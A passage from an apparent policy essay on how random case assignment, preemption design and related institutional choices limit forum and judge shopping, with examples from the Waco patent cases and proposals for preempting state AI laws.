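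Both sides did something like this in 2021, after the Biden administration required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. Republican-led states filed in conservative-leaning circuits. Unions then challenged the rule in six circuits, three of which had a majority of judges appointed by Democrats. The unions said the rule didn't go far enough, but Bloomberg Law's *Unions Test Vaccine Rule in Strategic Liberal Court Filings* (2021) called the filings "an apparent effort to support the emergency rule, not block it".

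Neither side gained much from its choice of circuits in the vaccine mandate litigation. A draw with ping-pong balls sent all 34 challenges to the conservative-leaning Sixth Circuit, according to ABA Journal's *6th Circuit picked to consider 34 challenges to vaccine mandate*. A panel there let the mandate take effect, but the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022.

The lottery doesn't cover the many challenges to federal rules that start in trial courts. One win there can block a rule nationwide even if the government wins every other case, so a challenger has a strong reason to pick a sympathetic judge. Mead recommends extending the lottery to these cases. Opponents of random assignment reply that looking for the best available judge is part of a lawyer's job, but that isn't a good reason for courts to allow it.

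If Congress creates a federal AI regulator, it could require challenges to the agency's rules to start in an appeals court, so that the lottery applies. The statute would have to make clear which challenges this covers. When opponents challenged a 2015 rule on which waters federal law protects, they filed in both trial and appeals courts because the statute was unclear about where the cases belonged. The lottery sent the appeals court cases to the Sixth Circuit, which put the rule on hold, but in 2018 the Supreme Court decided that the cases belonged in trial courts.

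### Patent cases after the Waco order

Random assignment had a measurable effect in Waco, Texas. From late 2018, anyone who filed a patent case in the Waco division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas was almost certain to get Judge Alan Albright, the division's only judge and a former patent litigator. Patent owners regarded him as favourable to them. By 2021 he was handling 23% of all patent cases filed in the country, according to Goodwin's *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment* (2022).

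On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco go at random to one of 12 judges, including Albright. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024), in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, compared the district's filings before and after the order with those in other federal trial courts. They left out cases related to earlier ones, which the order did not cover. Albright's share of new Waco patent cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%. Filings in the district fell by about 71%, from 76 a month to 22.

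Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that most patent owners who filed in Waco did so mainly to have Judge Albright hear their cases. Two of the three researchers had funding from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include frequent targets of patent suits. But the drop in filings was immediate and very large, so the funding is little reason to doubt their conclusion.

The exception for related cases was a large loophole. Lex Machina, a legal data firm, included related cases in its count and found that Albright still received 50% of the district's patent cases from the date of the order to the end of 2022, down from 95% earlier that year. In 2024 the district began requiring plaintiffs to justify claims that their cases were related (Patent Progress, 2024).

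Plaintiffs could also go to another court. Ganglmair and colleagues found little sign of this in filings up to October 2023, although earlier work by two of them suggested that about two-thirds of the missing cases would be filed elsewhere. Later figures make a shift look more likely. The neighbouring Eastern District of Texas received 1,245 patent cases in 2025, nearly double its 2023 total, and the law firm Finnegan attributes the rise partly to the changes in the Western District. Filings in the Western District fell from 867 in 2022 to 531 in 2025; the 2025 figure comes from The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026).

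In 2025 one Eastern District judge, Rodney Gilstrap, oversaw 19% of the country's new patent cases, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026). That is close to Albright's 23% in 2021. Patent filings also rose nationally, so not all of the Eastern District's growth came from Waco. But random assignment in one district seems to have moved much of the judge shopping to another.

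A national rule would close this gap. One bill in Congress would have barred any federal trial court from giving a plaintiff more than a 25% chance of drawing a particular judge. Courts would lose some expertise and speed under such a rule. Ganglmair and colleagues found that even among randomly assigned cases, those before Albright got earlier trial dates. Defendants before him also made fewer attempts to pause the case or get the patent thrown out early, which helps explain why patent owners liked him and the companies they sued did not.

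### Choosing before anyone knows who will gain

The parties could agree more easily on the 1988 lottery because neither could know which future cases it would help. By 2024 each party knew what it would gain or lose from random assignment in trial courts. Conservative litigants were winning orders against Biden administration policies by filing where a single sympathetic judge heard nearly every case. The Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders introduced competing bills, and Congress passed neither. In March 2024 the federal judiciary's policymaking body recommended assigning cases with statewide or nationwide effect at random across a whole district. The Northern District of Texas, where some of those judges sat, declined to change its practice.

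Congress could apply the same principle to AI by deciding now which subjects belong at the national level, with the decision taking effect only after the 2028 presidential election. Politicians would then have to choose without knowing who would run the federal agencies. The delay would be a serious drawback, since AI could change a great deal by then. It would also restrain companies less than parties, because large developers can already predict that they will usually want uniform rules.

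### Drafting preemption of state AI laws

Bullock's article, from November 2025, proposes four principles for preempting state AI laws:

1. Preemption should cover the same ground as the federal rule that comes with it. If Congress protects AI whistleblowers, for example, it could displace state AI whistleblower laws but not state rules on self-driving cars.
2. It should displace only fairly narrow categories of state law that legislators already understand.
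3. If Congress wants nobody to regulate a subject, it should decide that openly, instead of blocking the states now and promising a federal rule later.
4. It should leave room to redraw the line between state and federal authority as the technology changes.

The argument for these principles is mostly historical. Cities were the main regulators of electricity at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale prices. Nobody in the 1880s could have drawn that line, because power stations then served customers only a few miles away. Bullock finds that authority also moved back and forth between levels of government for railroads, aviation, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet.

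The third principle also follows from the worked example. A firm that already had a ceiling without a federal rule would have no reason to support a rule later, so Congress would have lost its best leverage.

Bullock considers Dean Ball's proposal a good starting point. Ball would require AI developers to meet national transparency rules slightly stronger than existing state ones. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and "mental health" for three years. Bullock objects that the mental health category is too broad, since Ball probably meant only laws on using AI for therapy. Bullock also thinks three years may be too long and suggests two, because ChatGPT was less than three years old when the article appeared.

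Ball's proposal also fits the first principle poorly. A national transparency rule could substitute for state disclosure laws, but not for a state law against discriminatory hiring tools. Congress could justify displacing such a law only by arguing on the merits that nobody should regulate the subject for three years.

Supporters of broader preemption have two good objections to Bullock's approach. Congress is so polarised that it may never amend a narrow law, and a bad state law can shape an industry before anyone repeals it. Bullock accepts that some harmful state laws would take effect, but argues that they would strengthen the case for preempting them. Colorado's AI Act is partial evidence for this, since it created support for preemption before the state replaced it. But if Congress is too divided to respond, a stronger case for preemption doesn't help a company that has to comply in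 the meantime.

Even if Congress preempts state laws only on subjects that federal rules cover, firms could also ask for thin federal rules on many subjects to displace state laws on all of them. A one-sentence federal rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves might then override every state law on how chatbots treat children. To prevent this, Congress would need to match preemption to the depth of the federal rules as well as their subject. Federal law on medical devices, for instance, bars states from imposing different requirements, but the federal government also regulates those devices extensively.

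The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 came closer to Bullock's principles than the June draft because its preemption matched its federal rules more closely. A three-year limit would bring it closer still, unless Congress kept renewing it.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it makes harder | Main cost or gap | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor | Using national law to remove strict state laws | Gives business little reason to support a bill | Common in federal law, but little direct evidence on venue shopping |
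| Narrow ceiling | Winning broad freedom from state law | Courts may read it widely | Mixed: most state aviation laws survived, but the airline ceiling grew |
| Waiver | Forcing every state to follow one rule | Moves the fight to whoever grants the waiver | Mixed: four calm decades for California's car standards, then repeated reversals |
| Sunset | Locking in a favourable ceiling | Congress can keep renewing it | Failed for internet taxes and credit reporting, though consumers got something in return for the second |
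| Return of power after a missed deadline | Using a slow agency to block the states | The agency can issue a weak rule on time | Thin: a harsher deadline worked for hazardous waste |
| Lead authority with override | Relying on a lenient home regulator | The lead authority still controls the pace | Good, but from a small number of European privacy cases |
| Single supervisor | Choosing among regulators | Gives lobbyists one target | Too recent to judge for AI; the Commerce Court is a warning |
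| Model laws and compacts | Citing differences between states as a reason for a ceiling | States can amend model laws; compacts may need Congress | Mixed: commercial law stayed largely uniform, privacy law did not |
| Balance and disclosure in standards bodies | Packing a committee or a vote | Small groups still lack staff and money | Weak: no before-and-after comparison |
| Random assignment | Picking a court or judge | Loses some expertise; must cover every court | Strong within one Texas district, but many cases seem to have moved to another |
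| Choice fixed in advance | Picking a level for the next expected result | Delay; companies can still predict their interests | Suggestive: Congress agreed on a lottery in 1988 but not in 2024 |
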